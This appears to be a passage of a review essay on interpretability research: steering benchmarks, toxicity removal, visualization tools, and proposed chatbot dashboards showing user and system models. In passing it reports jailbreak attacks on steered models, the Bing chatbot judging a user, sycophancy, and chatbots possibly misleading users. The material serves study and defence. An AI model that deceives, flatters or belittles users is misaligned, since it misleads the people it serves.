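Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model in *AxBench*. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models) and generated 144 training examples per concept. They tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and how well it could make the model write about the concept while still following an unrelated instruction.

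Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Detection scores are the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. These are the averages over the four settings:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
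|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (two low-cost methods) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of averages was the best detector but scored barely a quarter as high as prompting on steering. The linear probe did almost as well at detection but was nearly the worst at steering, so how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it controls that concept. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-weight model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-weight one, while the difference of averages hardly improved.

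Wu and colleagues did not test ITI. Their difference of averages resembles ITI's mass mean shift, but they applied it to the whole residual stream at one layer, and writing about a bridge is a different task from avoiding misconceptions. Steering methods may also be able to do better than they did in this comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, one of the two fine-tuning methods, when labelled data guides the choice of features. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

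### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

The lab's follow-up, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examines whether a model's training data determines how well steering works. A network has to represent more features than its activations have numbers, so the directions for different features overlap. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless feature, a shift of 10 along one also moves the activation 8 along the other. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring sign.

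The researchers first trained tiny transformers, whose activations had only four numbers, on sequences containing 12 features. A feature's entanglement was high when the training data had few examples of it, and fell toward the average of about 0.8 as they added more. They reasoned that a model trained on carefully filtered text might have a similarly tangled representation of toxicity.

To test this on a language model, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the full training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture. Probes on the attention heads of the 25% model detected toxicity only about one percentage point better on average than probes on the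 model trained without 4chan posts, but more heads reached high accuracy, and ITI depends on such heads.

The researchers then used ITI to shift 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic service, Perspective API, rated the results from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

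| Training data and steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic at almost the same loss. The advantage was less clear at higher strengths. With medium steering, the 10% model had a similar loss to the clean model with strong steering. It was far better on Toxigen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 10% model's lowest toxicity scores came with a loss of 3.23, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%.

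The toxic data also helped direct preference optimization, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. It reduced the Toxigen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses improved by less than two points with the toxic data. The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, compared with 80% or more without steering.

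Toxicity under steering fell as the share of toxic training data rose to 10%, then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues say the best share will differ between models and has to be found by experiment. They studied one concept in one small model, and measured entanglement directly only in the tiny transformers. All the Olmo models scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the test could hardly have detected damage to their general ability. Releasing the weights is also risky, since anyone who leaves out the steering gets the more toxic model.

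### Where ITI-style methods stand in 2026

Recent work has turned from whether steering can change behaviour to whether it is safe to rely on. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) proposes testing each method at one fixed setting, since a deployed system couldn't be adjusted for every new situation. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) argues that standard evaluations don't test enough for a shift's effects beyond its target. ITI's published results leave both issues largely open. The researchers chose its strength on TruthfulQA itself, and the clearest side effect they measured was a higher loss on ordinary text.

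These steering studies use small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the last case, so they are weak evidence of how ITI would work on the most capable current systems. Outside researchers can't easily find out, because steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not provide for their closed models. For someone who does have access, prompting is the first thing to try, and steering is most useful as an addition to it that takes little compute, or as a way to test what a direction does. A truth probe needs to be tested on the kind of text it will be used on, including negated statements and role-play, before anyone relies on its readings.

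## Interactive visualization as a way to study neural networks

Most of the evidence so far has been scores, such as a probe's accuracy or an average number of errors. A score measures only what the researcher already thought to test. When Li's team trained linear probes to find black and white discs, for example, the low accuracy did not show that "mine" and "yours" would be better labels. An interactive visualization that the viewer can rearrange shows many properties of a network at once, including some that nobody had thought to measure. Wattenberg and Viégas built such tools at Google before they came to Harvard, and the lab has continued the work.

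### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where people train a tiny neural network and watch it learn. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, including Wattenberg and Viégas, describe it in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) as a way to get a feel for neural networks without writing code.

The inputs are points in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. In the usual task, the network has to separate two classes of points. The user picks one of four data sets, ranging from two well-separated clusters to two interleaved spirals. The page draws each unit of the network as a box and each weight as a curve, whose colour shows the weight's sign and whose thickness shows its size. A small heatmap in each box shows that unit's output for every point in the square. In a network that learns well, straight lines divide the heatmaps near the input,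 and later heatmaps show curved regions formed by combining these divisions.

The user can change the number of layers and units, the learning rate, the noise in the data and other settings, then train the network again. The user can also add inputs such as x₁² and x₂². Suppose one class fills a disc around the centre and the other forms a ring around it. No straight line separates them, so a single unit that receives only x₁ and x₂ will fail. A unit that receives the squares can separate the classes by adding its inputs and applying a cutoff. The point (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the point (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 puts them in different classes.

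The heatmaps are most useful when a network fails, because the loss is high in every failed network but the pictures differ. In some failed networks, the weights shrink toward zero and the heatmaps never become more complex. When the learning rate is far too high, the connections grow thick and the heatmaps turn to harsh blocks of colour. In a network that succeeds, the viewer may see that a few units in an early layer have already solved the problem and that most of the others do almost nothing.

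The evidence that the tool teaches people is informal. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed on the spirals, and Reddit users competed to solve them. The researchers did not compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it. The tool has spread, however. Google built it into a machine learning course for employees and later opened the course to the public, according to *GAN Lab* (2018). *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) uses it as the model for a similar tool for quantum computing.

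### The Embedding Projector

Playground can draw everything its units compute because each input is only two numbers. A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a tool has to reduce them to two or three to plot them. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), also coauthored by Wattenberg and Viégas, presents a general tool for this. The user uploads any table of vectors, such as one for each word or song, and the tool draws them as a cloud of points.

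The tool offers three ways to reduce the dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most and uses two or three of them as axes. t-SNE places the points so that close neighbours stay close, but doesn't preserve larger distances. The third method lets the user define an axis with two text searches. The tool averages the points that match each search and uses the line from one average to the other as the axis. The mass mean shift in inference-time intervention uses the same arithmetic, but here it is used only for visualization. On a set of common e-mail phrases, this method showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases that end in a full stop and those that end in an exclamation mark.

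The viewer can rotate and zoom the cloud, colour the points by any label, and click on one to list its nearest neighbours. An engineer building a music recommender could check that "Stairway to Heaven" lies near "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go". The viewer can also select part of the cloud and rerun the reduction on those points alone.

The designers based these features on informal interviews with Google engineers and researchers, and the paper reports no user tests. Later tools handle much more data. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), from outside the lab, describes a tool that can draw millions of points and link them to other information, so that a user can, for example, filter nearly 200,000 wine reviews by country and rating.

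### Word meanings and sentence trees in BERT

BERT is a Google language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues, including Wattenberg and Viégas, used visualizations to find patterns in the model's activations, then tested those patterns with measurements.

In their tool, a user types a word and picks a layer. The tool finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing that word, runs them through BERT, and uses UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to plot the word's activation in each one. For "die", the points formed separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the points were also roughly ordered by how many people had died, a pattern nobody had set out to find.

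To check that the clusters were not an artifact of the visualization, the researchers averaged the full activations for each meaning of a word and assigned each new use to the meaning with the nearest average. This simple classifier scored 71.1 on a standard test of word meanings, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common meaning and 70.1 for the same method on an earlier model.

The researchers also tested whether changing a word's context moved its activation. They used "and" to join pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as one in which a man "went to London" and one in which a man "went prone on his stomach". The word's activation was closer to the wrong meaning 2.43% of the time in single sentences and 8.23% of the time in joined sentences, so BERT had mixed in meaning from the other sentence. Adding a random sentence had no such effect.

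The team's other pictures concern grammar. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had found that the *squared* distance between two words in BERT, after a linear map, roughly matches the number of links between them. Coenen and colleagues showed why squared distance is a natural fit for trees. Ordinary distances cannot represent most trees. If a word has three dependents, each one link from it and two links from the others, it would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible. Squared distances work if every link runs at right angles to all the others. Two words three links apart are then √3 apart, and the square of that distance is 3.

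The researchers drew BERT's version of these trees and coloured each link by how far its length differed from the ideal. The squared length should be 1, but its average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Prepositions also lay unexpectedly close to the words they related to. A single score for how well BERT's distances match the tree would not have shown these patterns. The researchers suggest that BERT represents something beyond the traditional grammar, though they did not establish what.

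### Concept activation vectors

With these tools, the viewer has to work out what a cluster or direction means. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts with a human concept and measures how much it affects a network's decisions.

To find out whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognizes zebras, a user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The user runs them through the network, stores the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's direction, **v**, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photo *x*, the method then measures how fast the network's zebra score would change if its activation moved slightly along that direction:

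sensitivity of *x* = ∇h(f(*x*)) · **v**

Here f(*x*) is the activation, h turns the activation into the zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity, so if 90 of 100 photos have one, the score is 0.9.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers retrained the vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a false result in which dots had seemed important for zebras. The remaining concepts included red for fire engines and, in a network whose labels did not mention gender, "female" for aprons.

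Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to estimate how much each relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. The researchers also showed pixel-by-pixel saliency maps to 50 people and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers did not give people the TCAV scores for the same task, so the study shows a weakness of the maps but not how well people would interpret the scores.

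The paper on Othello-GPT cites testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) as a forerunner of its latent saliency maps. The maps are made by flipping a disc completely, while TCAV takes a very small step and counts only whether the effect is positive. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount on every photo would therefore get a TCAV score of 1.

### Queries and keys in one picture

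Attention heads are harder to draw because a head computes a score for every pair of tokens. Most earlier tools showed these scores for one sentence or image at a time, so a researcher had to look through many examples to see whether a pattern was general. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the lab's tool for viewing many inputs together. The tool works on BERT, GPT-2, and ViT, a transformer that treats an image as a grid of patches. The versions used each have 144 heads.

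For each head, the tool takes the query and key of every token in 200 sentences, or of every patch in 4 to 10 images, and draws them all as points in one plot with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. The aim is for a query to lie close to the keys that get most of its attention. But attention depends on the product **q** · **k**, not on distance, and the two are related by

‖**q** − **k**‖² = ‖**q**‖² + ‖**k**‖² − 2 **q** · **k**

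If all queries and keys had the same length, a higher dot product between a query and a key would always mean a shorter distance between them. In real models the lengths differ, and the keys often lie far from the queries. Yeh and colleagues correct for this with two adjustments that leave the head's attention unchanged.

The first adjustment shifts all the keys by the same vector, so that they have the same centre as the queries. A head converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, and the shares depend only on the differences between scores. Take the query (1, 0) and the keys (3, 1) and (2, 4). The scores are 3 and 2, and the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting (2, 2) from both keys gives (1, −1) and (0, 2). Both scores fall by 2, to 1 and 0, so the shares are still 0.73 and 0.27.

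The other adjustment corrects for a difference in length. In GPT-2 the queries were on average much shorter than the keys, so a plot would show the queries bunched together among widely scattered keys. Multiplying every query by a number *c* and dividing every key by *c* leaves their dot products the same. For example, the query (0.5, 0) and the key (8, 0) have a dot product of 4 and lie 7.5 apart. With *c* = 4, both become (2, 0), so the distance falls to zero while the dot product is still 4. The team chose the *c* that made distance match attention best, giving more weight to nearby pairs. They mostly measured closeness by angle, which rescaling affects only in combination with the shift.

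After these steps, distance and attention score had an average rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT, −0.79 in GPT-2, and −0.87 and −0.88 in two versions of ViT, where −1 would be a perfect match. Distance is therefore a good guide to attention in BERT and a rougher one in GPT-2. These correlations seem to describe the vectors before the tool projects them into a plot, and projecting them can add errors.

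### What the shapes showed

The tool opens with a small plot for each of the 144 heads. Clicking a plot enlarges it, and clicking a point shows the sentence or image it came from, with lines marking the strongest attention. The viewer can colour points by position or length, search for a word in all the heads at once, and hide attention to special tokens.

| Model | What the viewer sees | What the head does |
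|---|---|---|
| BERT | A spiral, with later words nearer the middle | Attends to words that come shortly after |
| BERT | Many small clumps | Follows position even more strictly, often attending to the next word |
| BERT | Queries and keys on top of each other | Attends to the same word |
| ViT | Grey patches in order of brightness | Attends to patches of similar brightness |
| ViT | Coloured patches in order of hue | Attends to patches of similar hue |
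| ViT | Tight query–key pairs, far from other pairs | Each patch attends only to itself |

The researchers found the colour patterns using synthetic images they had made to look for them. With images of stripes, they found another head that sorted patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes. They also found that four heads in early layers of ViT attended to the patch on the left, right, top or bottom, while heads in slightly later layers attended to a whole row or column.

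Other findings were unexpected. Colouring GPT-2's points by length revealed the gap between queries and keys, which led the team to add the rescaling step. None of the experts they consulted could explain the gap, but a paper published soon afterwards identified runaway query and key lengths as a cause of unstable training. Many of GPT-2's later heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which may be where a head attends when no other token is relevant.

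After seeing in the visualization that some patches attended only to themselves, Yeh and colleagues directly compared the matrices that this head uses to compute queries and keys. The matrices had a correlation of 0.94, so the head had learned nearly the same transformation for both.

The evaluation consisted of interviews with four researchers, two of whom had been among the five consulted before the tool was built. The researchers found the view of all heads at once most useful, and two noticed on their own that GPT-2 attends to the first token. One worried that so many plots could be overwhelming. Another liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Nobody measured whether the tool helped people reach correct conclusions, or do so faster than with other tools.

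### How a projection can mislead

That worry is justified, and Wattenberg and Viégas had explained why years earlier. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), they and Johnson ran t-SNE on data whose true structure they knew. The method's perplexity setting is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

One example used 500 points drawn at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data had no real clusters. With a perplexity of 2, the plot showed distinct clusters anyway, because t-SNE was placing each point mainly by its one or two nearest neighbours, and even random points have those. With a perplexity of 30, the points were spread out evenly, which is accurate because random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Someone who adjusted the perplexity until clusters appeared would have chosen the wrong plot.

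t-SNE can misrepresent real clusters too. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them about the same size, because it evens out density by design. The distances between clusters in a plot may also mean nothing. The essay recommends looking at several plots with different settings.

PCA avoids some of these problems. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) describes a tool that uses PCA by default because it doesn't distort the overall shape and gives the same result every time. But PCA shows only a few directions in the data, so separate groups can overlap in the plot.

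The choice of inputs can mislead as much as the projection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021, with Viégas and Wattenberg as co-authors) examined the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. These sentences seemed to have something in common, but the pattern could be illusory, partly because common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The paper recommends repeating such experiments on several data sets. AttentionViz partly did this, and its plots for BERT had much the same shapes on different language data, except for one layered pattern that appeared only with pairs of sentences from a reasoning test.

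### From a picture to a causal test

Even an accurate picture of an attention head shows only where the head attends. It doesn't show what information the head copies, which Yeh and colleagues did not find a way to draw, or whether the model's output depends on the head. They cite earlier work in which removing most of a transformer's heads barely affected its performance, so a head with a striking spiral may not matter. To find out, researchers have to switch the head off or change its output, as the lab later did with the three heads that Qwen needed to check its sums. Two of the experts asked for features that would help with this kind of test.

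Makelov and co-authors argued in 2023 that interventions can also create interpretability illusions, in which changing a few directions inside an activation seems to confirm a wrong explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include sensible explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the edits.

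The lab often tested its visualizations from 2025 and 2026 with edits to the model, as it did for the grid of unrelated words and the plot of Othello-GPT's squares. The 2026 method for separating the properties that an attention head matches on addresses a question that AttentionViz left viewers to judge by eye.

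## The proposal that chatbots display their models of the user and of themselves

The lab built AttentionViz for researchers, but Viégas and Wattenberg also want ordinary users to see some of what a chatbot represents while they talk to it. *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) argued that a chatbot needs a dashboard beside the conversation, as a car needs one behind the wheel. The dashboard would show the system's internal representations of the user, called the user model, and of itself, called the system model. Viégas and Wattenberg described the argument as tentative and untested. At the time they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

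### A question in Portuguese

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts the conversation that led to the idea. In 2023 Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, was testing ChatGPT in Portuguese and asked what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. She told Wattenberg, and they wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender and what else it was inferring.

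In most situations, Portuguese makes a speaker choose a gender for the person addressed. English speakers can see something similar by giving ChatGPT their name and asking it to write about them in the third person.

The switch doesn't prove that ChatGPT has a user model. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that an enormous Markov chain, a program that picks each word from the statistics of the words before it, could behave the same way, because feminine forms are common in text near the word "dress". They guess that a gender feature inside the network changed value. This guess relies on what they call the world model hypothesis, that important aspects of a network's behaviour can be traced to an interpretable model of some part of its world. They cite Othello-GPT as evidence but accept that the opposite view is plausible. Their proposal needs only a weak version of the hypothesis, because displaying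 a few interpretable models could help even if the network might combine them with a mass of inscrutable statistics.

### Gauges in cars, trains and planes

Fuel gauges and thermometers help people use cars and ovens safely without understanding how they work inside. The closest existing parallel to the dashboard is the touchscreen in a Tesla, which shows the lanes, cars and pedestrians the car has detected, so the driver can judge how far to trust it. Tesla's engineers designed the car's model of the road, whereas researchers would have to find the model that a chatbot developed in training.

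Viégas drew another comparison from a visit to the National Railway Museum in York. The earliest steam locomotives had controls for going and stopping but no gauges for things such as water consumption, and the result, she said in Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was "a bunch of locomotive explosions and people dying". Railways later attached dynamometer cars, which were carriages full of measuring instruments, and safety improved. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a revised version of the essay for engineers, adds the examples of the altimeter and the artificial horizon, which made aircraft much safer and easier to control in the early twentieth century. It also points out that speedometers go together with speed limits. If several chatbot dashboards turned out to need the same gauges, regulators could set limits based on them.

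The comparison with physical instruments is weakest when it comes to knowing what a gauge measures. Engineers knew what pressure and altitude were before they built instruments for them, and they could check one instrument against another. With a chatbot, researchers first have to show that the network represents what they want to display, and then that their gauge measures it rather than something correlated with it.

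### Why these two models

A coding assistant might represent the programming language, the preferred style and the programmer's experience, and a tool for composers might represent musical genres. Viégas and Wattenberg expect designers to display these representations where they matter. They focus on the user and the system because every interface has both.

The user model matters because the right answer often depends on who is asking. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if fashion advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. A mistake about age or country would be worse in medical or legal advice. The user model might also contain judgements. In a widely reported exchange in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user." Other models show sycophancy, a tendency to express views that seem designed to please the user. Companies have shown people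 such profiles before, as Google did with its "Why This Ad" feature, but usually only on request and using attributes that their designers had chosen.

Bing then said, "I have been a good Bing." Viégas and Wattenberg take this as a hint of a system model, which they define loosely as any internal feature related to the system's overall behaviour. They avoid the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. Their main example is a feature that tracks whether the model is writing fiction or fact, since it learned from both. Viégas said in a 2023 talk that she wanted a warning light for "I just flipped from fact to fiction". Features related to deception or helpfulness would matter more for safety, if researchers could find them.

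### What the dashboard would show

The 2023 essay includes a mock-up with a panel to the left of the conversation, where the user chooses which parts of the two models to see. An orange highlight marks a sudden change, in this case from factual answers to something closer to fiction, because a feature that is usually unimportant may deserve attention when its value jumps.

Viégas and Wattenberg think plain lights and dials may be the best design. A cartoon face would imply much more than the data justify, while an old-fashioned gauge reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. They expect the hard part to be choosing which features to display. An accurate reading can still be unwelcome. Some programmers would be reassured to see the system's estimate of their skill, and others would be insulted. The user's gender is relevant to clothing advice, but automatic guesses about gender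 cause many problems. They suggest asking whether each feature is true, necessary and kind. They would make signs of danger, such as a negative judgement of the user, especially prominent, as cars do with the low-fuel light.

### Why not just ask the chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg argue for a separate display, rather than relying on a chatbot's answers about itself, because a system may contain information that it "cannot or will not express". *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on TalkTuner, cites evidence that language models are highly unreliable when they explain their own answers, and often give convincing but false explanations. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the activations directly, though it makes errors of its own.

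People read each other's faces and gestures as well as listening to words, and the essay presents the dashboard as a similar addition to conversation. It acknowledges that users might get useful information from a chatbot by asking the right questions. But a readout would be most valuable with a system that was trying to mislead its user, because it would give the user information that the system might not be able to see or control.

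### How an assigned role fades

Developers usually give a chatbot its role in a system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and that the user doesn't normally see. If the role fades, the user can tell only from the answers. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study by the lab and collaborators, measured how fast the role fades.

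The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was tested. Suppose the tested copy was told to always reply in French. To check it at round five, the researchers took a copy of the conversation up to that point, replaced the user's message from that round with a fixed test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer. A short program then gave the probability that the answer was in French. Because the test used a copy of the conversation, it didn't affect later rounds. The team wrote 100 system prompts, covering characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Each had a program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, so nobody had to judge the answers by hand.

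In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with a random pair of prompts, the tested copy on average followed its instructions less and less, with a significant drift within eight rounds. It also gradually took on the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. These are old models, and the researchers tested how well each one kept to its instructions, not whether it had an internal system model. But a system-model gauge is meant to catch this kind of change, where a role fades while the conversation looks normal.

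### Attention as a possible cause

For each token the chatbot wrote, Li and colleagues measured the total share of a head's attention that went to the system prompt, which they called π. In the head they plotted, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, π stayed nearly level within each answer and dropped sharply between answers. If the head had spread its attention evenly, π would have fallen smoothly as the conversation grew. A 100-token prompt would have received 20% of the attention when the text was 500 tokens long and 10% at 1,000.

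The researchers use a simplified transformer to explain how a model's attention to its system prompt could decline during a conversation. The vectors for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone of directions, and the text the model generates from them stays close to that cone. A user's messages add words whose vectors lie outside it, so the cone widens and the prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention. The mathematics assumes that the vectors for user tokens point in random directions, which isn't true of real messages. The measurements show only that the model's attention to the prompt and its adherence to it decline together, and the researchers present the causal link as a hypothesis.

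Their correction, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π to the power *k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1:

- attention to each system-prompt token is multiplied by π*ᵏ* / π
- attention to every other token is multiplied by (1 − π*ᵏ*) / (1 − π)

With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes about 0.32, so each prompt token gets 3.2 times as much attention as before and every other token gets about three-quarters as much. A share of 0.50 becomes 0.71, which is only 1.4 times as much. The correction is therefore strongest where attention has fallen furthest. It requires no training, and the shares still add up to 1.

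The team compared split-softmax with two other remedies for drift. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three made the chatbot follow its system prompt more closely but do worse on MMLU's exam questions, so the researchers compared them at equal drops in MMLU score. Split-softmax did as well as repetition or better, without using up space in the conversation. But at a similar drop in score, split-softmax was ahead early in the conversation and repetition was ahead later, when drift is the bigger problem. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and then became less effective. To save computation, these tests used only five system prompts. The success of split-softmax is only weak evidence that fading attention causes the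 drift, since forcing a model to attend more to its instructions would probably help whatever the cause.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for the chatbot's character in its activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to do this from a trait's name and a short description. A program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of responses, as in the mass mean shift. The experiments mainly covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a trait's vector to the activations made the models show that trait.

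The important result for a dashboard is that a trait's vector was already active before the model began an evil, sycophantic or hallucinated reply. The researchers found this using system prompts that encouraged the trait to different degrees. Anthropic suggests showing users these readings, so they could take an answer less seriously if the sycophancy vector was high.

Most of the other uses are for developers. When training had given a model a bad trait, subtracting the trait's vector afterwards reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better, because the model's weights then had to change less to fit the bad examples. The model's MMLU score also hardly fell. The vectors also identified training examples that would make a model worse, including some that another language model had missed. A persona vector fits the essay's loose definition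 of a system model because it is a direction that predicts and changes behaviour, but these results don't show that the model represents *itself* as evil or sycophantic.

### A chart of a chatbot's character

Many people now make companions by writing system prompts on sites such as Character.AI. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, uses persona vectors to show these people what their instructions might produce before the chatbot responds. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn explains that the team chose the design stage because that is where prevention is possible.

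They computed vectors for eight pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. The pairs include empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, and hallucinatory and truthful. To score a new system prompt, they take the activation **a** at its last token and measure how far it extends along the trait's vector **b**:

score = **a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖

If **a** is (2, 1) and **b** is (3, 4), the score is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The chart shows this score divided by the highest score that any of a set of extreme test prompts reached for that trait, so if the highest was 4, the chart shows the trait at 0.5. The chart is a ring whose segments stick out further for stronger traits, with good traits on the left in green, bad ones on the right in red and neutral ones at the bottom.

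To check the scores, the researchers had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5, and measured how much of the variation in the scores those levels explained. The levels explained 73% to 90% of it for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. The researchers had also used these prompts to choose the layer, which probably inflates the figures. The check compares the scores with what a prompt asks for, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot behaves that way, which is what the user wants to know.

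### What 80 people did with it

In the study, 80 American adults recruited online each wrote a system prompt for a companion that gives emotional support. They predicted its traits on scales from 0 to 10 and rated their trust in it. Then 42 saw the chart for their own prompt, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the companion and could rewrite the prompt at any time. They answered more questions at the end.

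The participants' predictions rose and fell with the scores, but were too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The team reads this as a bias toward optimism, though sycophancy was the only harmful trait that people clearly underestimated. The "actual" levels are the gauge's readings, and nobody checked whether the gauge or the participant was right about the chatbot when they disagreed. Karny and colleagues add that converting the participants' single scale for each pair of traits into two separate scores may have exaggerated the errors.

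People liked the chart, rating it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it made no measurable difference to what they did:

| | Saw the chart | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages exchanged | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Reached the character they wanted (1–7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust in the chatbot at the end (1–7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Of ten comparisons of the groups' survey answers, only the difference in trust was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.042). One such result in ten could easily happen by chance. The group that saw the chart had reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though not significantly more, and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups. The two groups' chatbots ended up with similar traits, and people who had seen the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The study didn't test whether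 the chart made their predictions more accurate. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy and too short for the chart to matter, and that people may need practice with it.

### When the gauge is wrong

Viégas and Wattenberg allow that a chatbot's internal models may be inaccurate or unstable, and they think instability is a reason to show them. At a stop light, the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system can be mistaken. If a chatbot's estimate of the user kept switching between adult and child, the user would know to clarify. Chen and colleagues make a similar point with early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel.

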